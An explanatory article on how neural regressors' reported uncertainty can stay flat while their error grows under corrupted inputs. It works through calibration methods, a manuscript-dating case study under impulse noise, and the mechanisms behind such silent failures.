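# Silent failure under input corruption: when a neural regressor's error grows and its reported uncertainty does not

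## What does a neural regressor report about its own uncertainty, and when is a failure silent?

A neural regressor is a neural network that predicts a number from an input such as a photograph or a sensor recording. The number might be a person's age, the distance to a car, the weeks of life left in a machine part, or the year a scribe wrote a page. Unlike a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of categories and can be exactly right, a regressor predicts on a continuous scale, so it is nearly always a little wrong and the size of its error matters. Many regressors therefore also report an uncertainty, a second number meant to give the likely size of the error.

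A neural regressor fails silently under input corruption when damage to the input, such as noise, blur or heavy compression, makes its error many times larger but hardly changes its reported uncertainty. The user then receives a badly wrong number with a small margin of error and no other warning.

### Error, intervals and coverage

Suppose a model estimates a person's age from a photograph $x$. If the true age is $y$ and the prediction is $\hat{y}$, the error is $|y-\hat{y}|$. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of this error over a test set, in years. A model with an MAE of three years may still be wrong by twenty years on some photographs, and the MAE doesn't identify which ones.

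A prediction interval is meant to supply that hint for each input. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bearing with a predicted remaining life of 120 ± 15 weeks, meaning that the range from 105 to 135 weeks should contain the true value 95% of the time. If the model's errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, the 15 weeks are 1.96 standard deviations, so the same uncertainty could be reported as a standard deviation of about 7.7 weeks. Both forms are used, so a reader has to check whether a table lists standard deviations or interval widths.

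Whether the stated rate is true is an empirical matter. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses that the interval allows, so that a 90% interval has $\alpha = 0.1$, and let $C_\alpha(x)$ be the interval for input $x$. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, define coverage on $N$ test examples as

$$\text{Coverage}(C_\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{y_i \in C_\alpha(x_i)\},$$

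where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the true value lies inside the interval and 0 if it does not. The intervals are calibrated when coverage equals $1-\alpha$. A fuller check repeats the count at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and plots the observed rate against the stated one. Coverage below the stated rate means that the model is overconfident, and coverage above it that the model is underconfident.

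Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single prediction can't be calibrated. It is also easy to fake. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model can cover the true value every time by always predicting the dataset average with an enormous variance, but its predictions are then uninformative. Coverage figures should therefore be reported with interval widths. Good calibration on one kind of data also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), methods with good coverage on familiar data fell to a mean coverage of 0.40–0.75 when the test data lay far from the training data.

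### Five ways to build an interval

The simplest addition to an ordinary regressor is a variance head. The network gets two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which share most of their layers. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one example is, up to constants,

$$\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)}.$$

The training data contain no labels for the variance. The loss supplies the pressure indirectly: a larger $\sigma^2$ shrinks the error term but raises the logarithm, and for a given squared error the sum is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals that squared error. The head thus learns to predict how large the network's squared errors tend to be on inputs like those in the training set. The interval follows from the Gaussian curve:

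$$C_\alpha(x) = \mu(x) \pm \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The multiplier is 1.645 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% one.

Quantile regression drops the Gaussian assumption and trains the network to output the two ends of the interval. For a 90% interval, these are the 5% quantile, below which the true value should fall one time in twenty, and the 95% quantile. For a quantile level $\tau$, the training loss, called the pinball loss, multiplies the absolute error by $\tau$ when the output is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. At $\tau = 0.95$, an output that is too low produces nineteen times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the output up until only about 5% of the training targets lie above it.

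A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, with the same design and the same training data but different random starting weights. Training takes each to a somewhat different solution. If every one of the $M$ networks has its own variance head, the usual way to merge them is

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mu_i(x), \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\big(\hat{\mu}(x)-\mu_i(x)\big)^2 + \sigma_i^2(x)\Big].$$

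The merged mean and variance then go into the Gaussian interval above. The interval widens when the networks disagree or when the individual heads predict high variance.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one trained network. During training, dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal activations to zero at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but here they leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, with a new random selection each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction and their spread is the uncertainty. If the network has a variance head, the ensemble formulas apply, with passes in place of networks. The method takes more computing time, since a single prediction may require fifty passes.

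Split conformal prediction can be wrapped around any regressor after training. The developer sets aside a calibration set of examples that the network did not train on, records the absolute error $|y_i-\hat{y}_i|$ on each, and finds the value $Q_{1-\alpha}$ that a fraction $1-\alpha$ of these errors do not exceed. The interval for a new input is

$$C_\alpha(x) = \hat{y}(x) \pm Q_{1-\alpha}.$$

For an exact guarantee with $n$ calibration examples, $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. With 999 photographs and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 900th smallest error. The interval then contains the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$, on average over inputs, for any network and any distribution of errors. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples together with the new one leaves their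 joint distribution unchanged. A noisy photograph that arrives after a calibration set of clean ones does not meet this condition. In this basic form, the interval also has the same width, $2Q_{1-\alpha}$, for every input, so the width can't be used to identify photographs with larger errors. Some variants divide each error by an estimate of how hard the input is, which lets the width vary.

Another variant, evidential regression, needs only one network and one pass. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (Chodavarapu, 2026) uses it to date manuscripts.

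### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

The terms in the ensemble variance correspond to a standard distinction in the literature between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, repeated measurements of a table with a ruler differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make the ruler more precise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better training data reduces it. For example, a network trained on one cat and a hundred dogs has high epistemic uncertainty about cats.

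The average of the $\sigma_i^2$ serves as the aleatoric part of the merged variance, and the spread of the $\mu_i$ around their mean serves as the epistemic part. Gustafsson and colleagues note that a single network with a variance head, or with quantile outputs, captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Conformal prediction does not separate the two; it measures how large the errors were without identifying their cause.

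The distinction matters for corrupted inputs because corruption could, in principle, raise either part. A blurred face is ambiguous, which should raise the aleatoric part. It may also be unlike anything in the training set, which should raise the epistemic part. Valdenegro-Toro states the general expectation that noisier sensor input should produce higher output uncertainty. The formulas above don't guarantee this, because each network computes its means and variances from the same damaged input.

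### Corruptions

A corruption is damage to the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, a photograph of a forty-year-old still shows a forty-year-old after a faulty transmission damages it. Corruptions differ from adversarial changes, which an attacker tailors to a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish the two by what a test measures. Corruption tests measure average performance under damage chosen without regard to the network, while adversarial tests measure worst-case performance under small changes designed to fool it.

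Four corruptions come up most often:

- Gaussian noise adds a small random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel, much as a camera does in poor light.
- Impulse noise replaces a random fraction of the pixels with extreme or random values and leaves the others untouched, as errors in stored or transmitted bits can do; when the values are only black and white, its name is salt-and-pepper noise.
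- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and in the Gaussian version, as *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) describes it, the weights fall with distance.
- JPEG compression discards image detail to save space and leaves visible artefacts when the setting is aggressive.

Tests apply each corruption at several strengths, called severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich used five severities for each of 15 corruption types, giving the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C. This benchmark is for image classifiers, but later work on regressors often borrows from it. The five levels are a convention, and *ConwayNet* (2026), a study of noise in image classifiers, adds four more that approach pure noise. A claim that a model is "robust to blur" therefore means little unless it gives the severity.

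### One prediction and one test condition

Gianni (2026), in *Predicting silent failures of learned inference under restricted access*, offers the cleanest definition for a single prediction. The setting is X-ray imaging of regions that the rays barely reach, but the definition carries over to any regressor. A system can be uncertain and report a wide interval. Or its interval can exclude the truth while every check that works without knowing the truth stays quiet. A failure is silent when both of these hold:

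$$y \notin C_\alpha(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{no alarm sounds for } x.$$

An alarm here is anything that can stop or flag a prediction during use. It may be a separate monitor that inspects the input, but often it is only a threshold on the reported uncertainty. In selective prediction, for example, the system releases a prediction if its uncertainty is below a set limit and otherwise abstains. If the error grows but the reported uncertainty does not, the interval is too narrow to contain the true value, and the uncertainty stays below the threshold that would trigger the alarm.

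On its own, this definition also includes some harmless cases. A perfectly calibrated 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, and most of those misses are small and trigger no alarm. The user accepts that error rate by choosing a 90% interval. By contrast, a miss of at least five standard deviations should happen only about once in 1.7 million predictions if the errors are Gaussian. Distinguishing a run of bad luck from a defect requires looking at many predictions together.

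Here, silent failure describes a test condition, meaning one corruption at one severity applied to a whole test set. A condition shows silent failure when the mean error grows far more than the mean reported uncertainty, coverage falls well below the stated rate, and no other check flags the inputs. Chodavarapu also applies the phrase to a condition, writing that the manuscript-dating model "fails silently" under impulse noise. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) judges silent failure by condition too, but in models that answer multiple-choice questions from text, images and sound. It tracks the share of wrong answers that come with high confidence, and treats a rise in that share under corruption as a sign of silent failure.

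The mean error and mean $\sigma$ should be reported with coverage. Whether error has grown "far more" than $\sigma$ is a judgement, whereas coverage can be checked against a stated target. Also, if a regressor's intervals are very wide on clean data, its error can triple and the intervals can still cover the truth at the stated rate. If errors are Gaussian and the reported standard deviation $\sigma$ is correct, the MAE is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$, or about $0.8\,\sigma$. An MAE several times larger than the mean $\sigma$ is therefore a bad sign, even without computing coverage.

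In an invented example, three age-estimating regressors behave identically on clean photographs, with an MAE of 3.2 years and a reported standard deviation of 4 years. A human checks any estimate with a reported standard deviation above 10 years. Then a camera fault adds impulse noise to every photograph, and all three regressors become equally inaccurate. The figures assume Gaussian errors centred on zero and about the same reported uncertainty for every photograph in a row.

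| Condition (invented figures) | MAE, years | Mean reported standard deviation, years | Coverage of 90% intervals | Sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs, all three regressors | 3.2 | 4 | 90% | none |
| Noisy photographs, regressor A | 20 | 25 | 90% | all |
| Noisy photographs, regressor B | 20 | 12 | 57% | all |
| Noisy photographs, regressor C | 20 | 4.5 | 23% | none |

Suppose every regressor predicts an age of 75 from one noisy photograph of a forty-year-old. Regressor A reports a standard deviation of 25 years, so its 90% interval runs from about 34 to 116. The interval is too wide to be useful as an estimate of age, but it contains the true age, and the failure is loud because anyone can see from the width that something is wrong. Regressor C reports a standard deviation of 4.5 years, so its interval runs from about 68 to 82. Its failure is silent because the narrow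 interval gives no reason to check the photograph, even though the error of 35 years is nearly eight times the reported standard deviation.

Regressor B is overconfident, but its failure is not silent. Its intervals are much too narrow and miss the truth 43% of the time, yet its uncertainty has tripled, which is enough to cross the 10-year threshold and raise the alarm. With a threshold of 15 years, the same outputs would raise no alarm and every miss would be silent. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the alarm as well as the network, and calling B poorly calibrated doesn't capture that. A test that recorded only the MAE would have given A, B and C the same score.

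### Why a misleading interval can be worse than none

Valdenegro-Toro ranks overconfidence as the worst kind of miscalibration, because an interval that is too narrow creates false security, and underconfidence as the second worst, because an interval that is too wide wastes effort. Gustafsson and colleagues argue that a model that is occasionally confident and wrong may be less suitable for safety-critical use than one that reports no uncertainty.

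Uncertainty intervals help an operator decide which predictions to check. Without them, the operator has no grounds for trusting one prediction over another and, if the stakes are high, will check them all or allow a generous margin of error. An operator who has intervals can check the wide ones and accept the narrow ones, which saves a great deal of work as long as narrow intervals go with small errors. If a corruption increases the error but leaves the interval narrow, the operator accepts a prediction that needed checking. Even a modest shortfall in coverage matters. One of Chodavarapu's comparison models, a deep ensemble, produced 90% intervals that covered only 79.7% of clean test samples, so they missed the true value about twice as often as a historian relying on them would expect.

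Chodavarapu also makes the opposing argument, that a model with no estimate of its own uncertainty is of little use to a historian, however small its average error. Both positions can be right because they assume different users. A misleading interval harms someone who trusts it and would otherwise have checked every date by hand. It does no harm to a user who would have accepted every date anyway, and that user still benefits from the intervals on clean pages, where they work.

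## What happened when a manuscript-dating model was given impulse noise?

Chodavarapu trained a network to estimate the date of a medieval manuscript page from its appearance alone. The network's mean error was 5.4 years on clean pages but rose above 200 years under impulse noise, "without a corresponding rise in uncertainty".

### Three books and three dates

The pages come from DIVA-HisDB, a public collection of 150 page images, 50 from each of three codices (handwritten books). According to the University of Fribourg's *DIVA-HisDB* page, its makers built it for tasks such as layout analysis and writer identification, and they do not list dating. Chodavarapu cut the pages into overlapping squares of 224 × 224 pixels and discarded the blank and blurry ones, which left 151,936 patches: 105,017 for training, 23,405 for validation and 23,514 for testing. No page has patches in both the training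 and test sets, but all three codices appear in the test set, so the test measures performance on new pages from books the model had trained on.

Each patch's label is the midpoint of its codex's assigned period, so the training data had only three target values. Chodavarapu doesn't list them, but the midpoints of the stated periods would be 900, 990 and 1300.

The online library of Swiss manuscripts, e-codices, gives other dates. It dates CSG18 to around 1000 (*Composite manuscript, astronomical clock of Pacificus of Verona*, 2005), CSG863 to the second quarter of the eleventh century (*Pharsalia libri decem*, 2006), and CB55, a copy of Dante, to the first half of the fourteenth century, less than twenty years after Dante's death in 1321 (*Dante, Inferno e Purgatorio (Codex Guarneri)*, 2009). The University of Fribourg's *ICDAR2017 Competition on Layout Analysis for Challenging Medieval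 Manuscripts* (2017), written by the dataset's makers, and *A Survey of Historical Document Image Datasets* (2022) both put the two CSG codices in the eleventh century and CB55 in the fourteenth.

| Codex | Period in the study | Midpoint | Date in e-codices | Clean MAE, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSG18 | 850–950 | 900 | around 1000 | 9.6 |
| CSG863 | 960–1020 | 990 | 1025–1050 | 7.4 |
| CB55 | 1275–1325 | 1300 | 1321–1341 | 1.1 |

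The 5.4 years are thus the average distance to an assigned label, and the label itself may be a century out.

With three labels, a network can also score well by recognising which book a patch comes from. It could do this from the script, the parchment or the scanner settings. Chodavarapu argues that the network uses the script, because heat maps of the pixels that most influence the output concentrate on ink strokes, and because the network's internal features form a separate cluster for each book. The heat maps are some evidence for this, but the clusters are not, since a network that sorted patches by parchment colour would produce them too.

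### The evidential head

The body of the network is an EfficientNet-B2, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. It turns each patch into 1,408 numbers, which pass through one more layer to an output head with four values. The head follows the design in *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020).

An ordinary variance head outputs one mean and one variance. An evidential head outputs a whole distribution over possible means and variances, called a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution:

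$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta).$$

The four outputs are $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The predicted date is $\gamma$. The shape $\alpha$ and scale $\beta$ describe how large the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is likely to be. The remaining output, $\nu$, acts as a count of imaginary observations behind the prediction: at $\nu = 4$, the mean is about as certain as if it were the average of four measurements. From these, Amini and colleagues obtain both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. The aleatoric part is the expected value of $\sigma^2$, and the epistemic part is the variance of $\mu$:

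$$\text{aleatoric variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

Averaging over all possible means and variances gives a Student-t predictive distribution for the date $y$. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the two terms above.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this distribution's density at the labelled date. With $\Omega = 2\beta(1+\nu)$, the loss for one patch is

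$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\nu} - \alpha\log\Omega + \left(\alpha+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\log\big((y-\gamma)^2\nu+\Omega\big) + \log\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\frac{1}{2})},$$

where $\Gamma(\cdot)$ is the gamma function. A second term penalises confident mistakes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

The penalty multiplies the error by the total evidence, $2\nu+\alpha$, so the network learns to output little evidence on patches that it dates badly. Amini and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0$ makes the model overconfident and that a large $\lambda$ inflates its uncertainty. Chodavarapu used $\lambda = 0.1$.

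Both terms act only on training patches. Chodavarapu randomly cropped, flipped and rotated those patches and shifted their colours, but does not list noise among the changes. Nothing in training therefore linked impulse noise to low evidence.

### Which uncertainty did the study report?

Chodavarapu writes the total variance as

$$\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}\cdot\frac{1}{\nu},$$

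and describes it as the aleatoric part multiplied by an epistemic scaling factor. In the original method this expression is the epistemic term alone. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, labels it the same way, while noting that other researchers dispute whether the term really measures a model's ignorance.

The difference can be large. Suppose the aleatoric standard deviation is 20 years and $\nu = 4$. The aleatoric variance is then 400 and the epistemic variance 100, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$ years. Chodavarapu's formula would give only 10 years.

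The published results suggest that the code followed the printed formula, though a misprint is possible. Chodavarapu measured the Spearman correlation between each type of uncertainty and the error on clean test patches. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.729 for aleatoric uncertainty, −0.011 for epistemic and 0.258 for the total. Chodavarapu also reports, from maps of one patch per codex, that epistemic uncertainty was close to zero everywhere. If the total were the sum of the two, the epistemic part would hardly change the ranking, and the total should have correlated with error about as well as the aleatoric part did.

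The uncertainty that didn't rise enough under impulse noise may therefore not have been the full predictive uncertainty. The aleatoric part could have risen while the reported figure stayed flat, provided that $\nu$ also rose. Chodavarapu gives no separate aleatoric figures for corrupted patches, so we can't tell whether this happened.

### Performance on clean pages

The mean reported uncertainty on clean test patches was 21.3 years, and the 90% intervals were 70.0 years wide on average, or about 35 years either side of the predicted date. The reported uncertainty is evidently a standard deviation, since $2 \times 1.645 \times 21.3 \approx 70$. These intervals covered 92.6% of the labels. MC dropout's intervals covered 88.2% and were 56.4 years wide on average. The deep ensemble's were only 8.6 years wide, and their coverage was much lower.

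Chodavarapu calls the evidential model the best calibrated of the three. That is true of its coverage, but its intervals are very wide relative to its errors. The network dated 93% of clean patches to within five years of the label, so a fixed interval of ±5 years on every patch would have had about the same coverage at a seventh of the width.

The reported uncertainty did help to sort the patches by error. Discarding the least certain tenth cut the MAE from 5.4 to 2.3 years, which implies that the discarded patches had an MAE of about 33 years. The most certain fifth had an MAE of 0.5 years. Chodavarapu proposes that curators use the uncertainty to decide which dates an expert should check, but the evidence for this is mixed even on clean pages. The correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and error was 0.873 within CSG863 but slightly below zero within CSG18 and CB55.

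### Blur, contrast and compression

Chodavarapu then degraded the test patches and recorded the mean error and mean uncertainty again. The growth factors and half-widths in the table below are calculated from those figures, and each half-width is 1.645 times the mean uncertainty.

| Condition | MAE, years | Mean uncertainty, years | Growth in MAE | Growth in uncertainty | Approximate 90% half-width, years |
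|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.4 | 21.3 | – | – | 35 |
| Low contrast | 6.4 | 22.6 | 1.2× | 1.1× | 37 |
| Mild JPEG | 8.3 | 22.8 | 1.5× | 1.1× | 38 |
| Mild blur | 19.5 | 33.7 | 3.6× | 1.6× | 55 |
| Strong JPEG | 62.6 | 33.3 | 11.6× | 1.6× | 55 |
| Strong blur | 92.6 | 66.3 | 17.1× | 3.1× | 109 |
| Impulse noise | over 200 | no figure given | over 37× | no figure given | 35 if uncertainty stayed at the clean value |

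Uncertainty rose in every row that gives a figure, but always by less than the error. This did little harm under low contrast, mild JPEG compression and mild blur, because the intervals were already so wide. Under strong blur, the mean error came close to the interval's half-width, although the uncertainty tripled, which would at least have alerted a curator.

Strong JPEG compression is a worse case. The mean error exceeded the half-width and was more than three times the error under mild blur, yet the mean uncertainty was almost the same in both cases. A curator who sees an uncertainty of about 33 years therefore can't tell whether to expect an error of 20 years or 60. Chodavarapu describes the uncertainty as a versatile indicator of image quality, which is true for blur but only partly true for compression.

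These averages don't determine the coverage. The mean error would be 62 years if every patch were 62 years out, or if one patch in five were 310 years out (the distance from the CSG863 midpoint to the CB55 midpoint) and the rest were exactly right. With intervals of ±55 years on every patch, coverage would be zero in the first case and 80% in the second. Chodavarapu reports coverage only for clean pages.

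### Impulse noise

The impulse-noise result appears only in the caption of an appendix figure. The figure covers eight conditions, while the table in the main text covers six and omits impulse noise. Chodavarapu gives no numbers for the share of pixels replaced or the resulting uncertainty, so "without a corresponding rise" could mean a small rise or none.

A small rise in the reported uncertainty would not have been enough to match the error. If the errors were Gaussian and the uncertainty correct, an MAE of 200 years would correspond to a standard deviation of about 250 years, nearly twelve times the value for clean inputs. Even if the uncertainty had doubled, the interval's half-width would have been 70 years, about a third of the mean error.

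The averages put a rough upper limit on coverage. Suppose the mean uncertainty stayed at 21.3 years and no prediction was off by more than 400 years, the distance between the earliest and latest midpoints. Patches whose intervals contain the label can then contribute at most 35 years to the mean error. The other 165 years must come from patches whose intervals miss the label, and at no more than 400 years each, that takes at least 41% of the patches. Coverage would then be at most 59%, compared with the stated 90%.

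The doubtful labels don't explain the failure, because the mean distance from those same labels grew from 5.4 to over 200 years. The noise must have moved the predictions by more than 194 years on average, whatever the correct dates are. The noisy predictions were also worse than a constant guess. If the labels are 900, 990 and 1300 and each codex supplies a third of the patches, always predicting 990 gives an MAE of 133 years.

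The checks Chodavarapu used to prepare the data would probably not have caught the noisy patches either. One check removed patches with low Laplacian variance, a measure of sharpness that rises with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Impulse noise creates many such changes, so a noisy patch would score as very sharp.

Amini and colleagues had found the opposite when they introduced evidential regression. They trained a network to estimate depth from photographs of indoor scenes, then added adversarial noise of increasing strength to the test photographs. Error and uncertainty rose together. Uncertainty also rose when they gave the network outdoor driving scenes. The two studies differ in task and training data, and also in the noise they used. This adversarial noise changes many pixels slightly, while impulse noise replaces some pixels completely. The uncertainty from an evidential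 head can thus rise under one kind of corruption but not under another.

Chodavarapu does not mention the failure in the abstract, writing instead that predicted uncertainty increases as image degradation worsens, and in the conclusion calls it a reliable indicator of scan quality. In the appendix caption, Chodavarapu limits that claim to blur and JPEG compression and advises users to filter out impulse noise before running the model, but reports no test of such a filter.

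### Scripts the network had never seen

The network also failed in the same way on undamaged pages. When Chodavarapu gave it manuscripts in a family of scripts absent from the training data, the MAE exceeded 300 years and the epistemic uncertainty did not spike.

The same study's discussion section predicts the opposite, that epistemic uncertainty "would increase dramatically" on an unfamiliar script and so warn the user. In the limitations that follow, Chodavarapu reports that this did not happen and suggests that the three training scripts are so distinct that the network never learned what a partly familiar script looks like. Chodavarapu proposes training on a broader collection, in which scripts from neighbouring centuries share features.

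The evidence on unseen scripts is weaker than the evidence on corruptions, because Chodavarapu does not identify the scripts, give the number of pages or report the total uncertainty. The result still counts against relying on epistemic uncertainty to flag this model's errors. Epistemic uncertainty was near zero on familiar scripts and did not rise sharply on unseen ones, so it would have given a curator no reason to question a date that was three centuries off.

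## Why can the error grow while the reported uncertainty stays flat?

A regressor is usually trained without damaged inputs, so it has no examples from which to learn to raise its uncertainty when corruption makes its prediction wrong. Several mechanisms can then keep the uncertainty flat while the error grows. Some can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The evidence for others comes from small experiments, and their role in any particular failure, such as the manuscript model's under impulse noise, is a conjecture.

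### A variance head learns only where there are training data

The calculation that shows why a variance head works also shows where it stops working. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the training inputs and $s(x)$ the variance that the head reports. With unlimited training data, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood becomes

$$\int p(x)\left[\log s(x) + \frac{m(x)}{s(x)}\right]dx, \qquad m(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \,\big|\, x\big],$$

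where $m(x)$ is the network's mean squared error at $x$. If the network is flexible enough to set $s(x)$ separately at each input, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ at a given $x$ is

$$p(x)\left[\frac{1}{s(x)} - \frac{m(x)}{s(x)^2}\right].$$

Where $p(x) > 0$, this is zero only if $s(x) = m(x)$, so the head learns the mean squared residual. Where $p(x) = 0$, it is zero for every value of $s(x)$, so reported variances of 1 and 10,000 fit the training data equally well.

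A page with a tenth of its pixels turned black or white practically never occurs in a training set of clean pages. The network still reports a variance for it, because the weights it learned on clean pages produce some output for any input. The derivation shows that nothing in the loss makes this variance rise, but it doesn't prove that the variance will be too low.

A corruption can change a network's prediction without changing its reported uncertainty. Suppose the last layer computes the mean as $w_\mu \cdot \phi + b_\mu$ and the logarithm of the variance as $w_\sigma \cdot \phi + b_\sigma$, where the features $\phi$ are the numbers that the earlier layers extract from the input. If a corruption shifts the features by $\Delta$, the mean changes by $w_\mu \cdot \Delta$ and the log-variance by $w_\sigma \cdot \Delta$. A shift at right angles to $w_\sigma$ but not to $w_\mu$ therefore changes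 the prediction and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. For the standard deviation to grow tenfold, $w_\sigma \cdot \Delta$ must equal $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If $w_\sigma \cdot \Delta$ is negative, the reported uncertainty shrinks, even if the error grows.

Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, saw the problem in an example with one input variable. They drew $x$ uniformly between 0 and 10 and generated targets from

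$$y = x\sin x + 0.3\,\epsilon_1 + 0.3\,x\,\epsilon_2,$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are standard Gaussian noise. The noise's standard deviation thus rises from 0.3 at one end of the range to about 3 at the other. The network's mean matched the true curve almost perfectly within the range. Its variance was too low there, and it did not increase outside the range, where the mean was badly wrong.

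One explanation for the low predicted variance within the range of the training data is a shortage of local data. A spread can't be estimated from a single observation unless the mean is known, so an isolated training point helps to fit the mean but provides almost no information about the variance. A regressor can therefore be overconfident even before its inputs are corrupted.

Their remedy for the region outside is to build the missing behaviour into the network. It measures the distance $\delta$ from an input to the nearest of a set of points that represent the training data, and reports

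$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \big(1-v(\delta)\big)\,\sigma^2_\theta(x) + v(\delta)\,\eta,$$

where $\sigma^2_\theta$ is the ordinary variance head, $\eta$ is a variance fixed in advance, and $v$ rises from about 0 to 1 with distance. Combined with changes to the training procedure, this was the only one of six methods to follow the changing noise level without underestimating it and still report a high variance outside the range. A plain variance head, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble were among the other five.

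The remedy depends on a useful measure of distance between inputs. Distance is easy to measure when the input is a single number, but a small shift of the camera can make two photographs of the same page differ at every pixel. Stirn and Knowles found in 2020 that the combined method can severely overestimate the variance in high-dimensional settings, according to *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022).

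### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Measuring distance between features instead of pixels fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem under the name feature collapse. Everything the network outputs is a function $h$ of the features $\phi(x)$. If $\phi(x') = \phi(x)$, then $h(\phi(x')) = h(\phi(x))$, so the two inputs get the same prediction and the same variance whatever output layer the network uses.

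Collapse is sometimes harmless. If noise does not change a page's features, the predicted date stays right, and the network is robust to that noise. Silent failure requires the features to move close to those of a familiar input with a different answer.

The manuscript model may have failed in this way. If the noise had made the network map every patch to where it maps CB55, the latest of the three books, the mean error would have been about 237 years (assuming equal numbers of patches per book), which fits the reported figure of over 200. Chodavarapu found that CB55 patches had the lowest average aleatoric uncertainty, so the misplaced patches could have looked unusually reliable. Confirming this conjecture would require the predictions for each book.

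Collapse happens because an ordinary training loss doesn't reward a network for preserving differences that don't help predict the target. In deep kernel learning, collapse even lowers the loss. This method passes a network's features to a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similarity to the training examples and returns to a wide default uncertainty far from all of them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) attributes the collapse to a loss term that decreases as the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples decreases. If two examples have similarity $k$ to each other and 1 to themselves, the determinant is $1-k^2$, which approaches zero as their features move together. The network can therefore reduce the loss by making its features more alike.

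Mukhoti and colleagues measured the effect in classifiers. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and estimated the density of training features around the features of each test image. The densities for pictures of clothing overlapped with those for digits in two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, but not in a residual network trained to preserve distances.

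The condition such a network should satisfy has two sides:

$$K_L\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \;\le\; K_U\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad K_L > 0.$$

The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping the features of distant inputs far apart. The upper bound stops a small change in the input from moving the features a long way. Residual networks seem well suited to this because each block computes $x + g(x)$. If the distance between any two outputs of $g$ is at most $L < 1$ times the distance between their inputs, the triangle inequality gives $K_L = 1-L$ and $K_U = 1+L$ for the block. Developers enforce this condition with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch distances.

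For most image networks, though, the guarantee does not hold. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function with fewer outputs than inputs can satisfy the two-sided condition. The manuscript network turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,408 features, so from any patch there are at least 149,120 independent directions in which a very small change to the pixels leaves the features unchanged to first order.

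Spectral normalisation nevertheless works well in practice, and Smith and colleagues looked for the reason in image frequencies. Low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. Image networks reduce resolution with strided convolutions, which move a filter across the image in steps of two or more pixels. A step of two gives the same result as applying the filter at every pixel and then discarding every other row and column. The smaller grid can represent only the lower half of the original frequency range in each direction. Finer detail either vanishes or reappears as a false coarse pattern (aliasing).

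A difference between two images therefore survives the reduction only if some of it lies in the low frequencies. Smith and colleagues proved that if low frequencies dominate the difference between two inputs, a residual block with $L < 1$ keeps their low-frequency distance above a fixed fraction of its original value.

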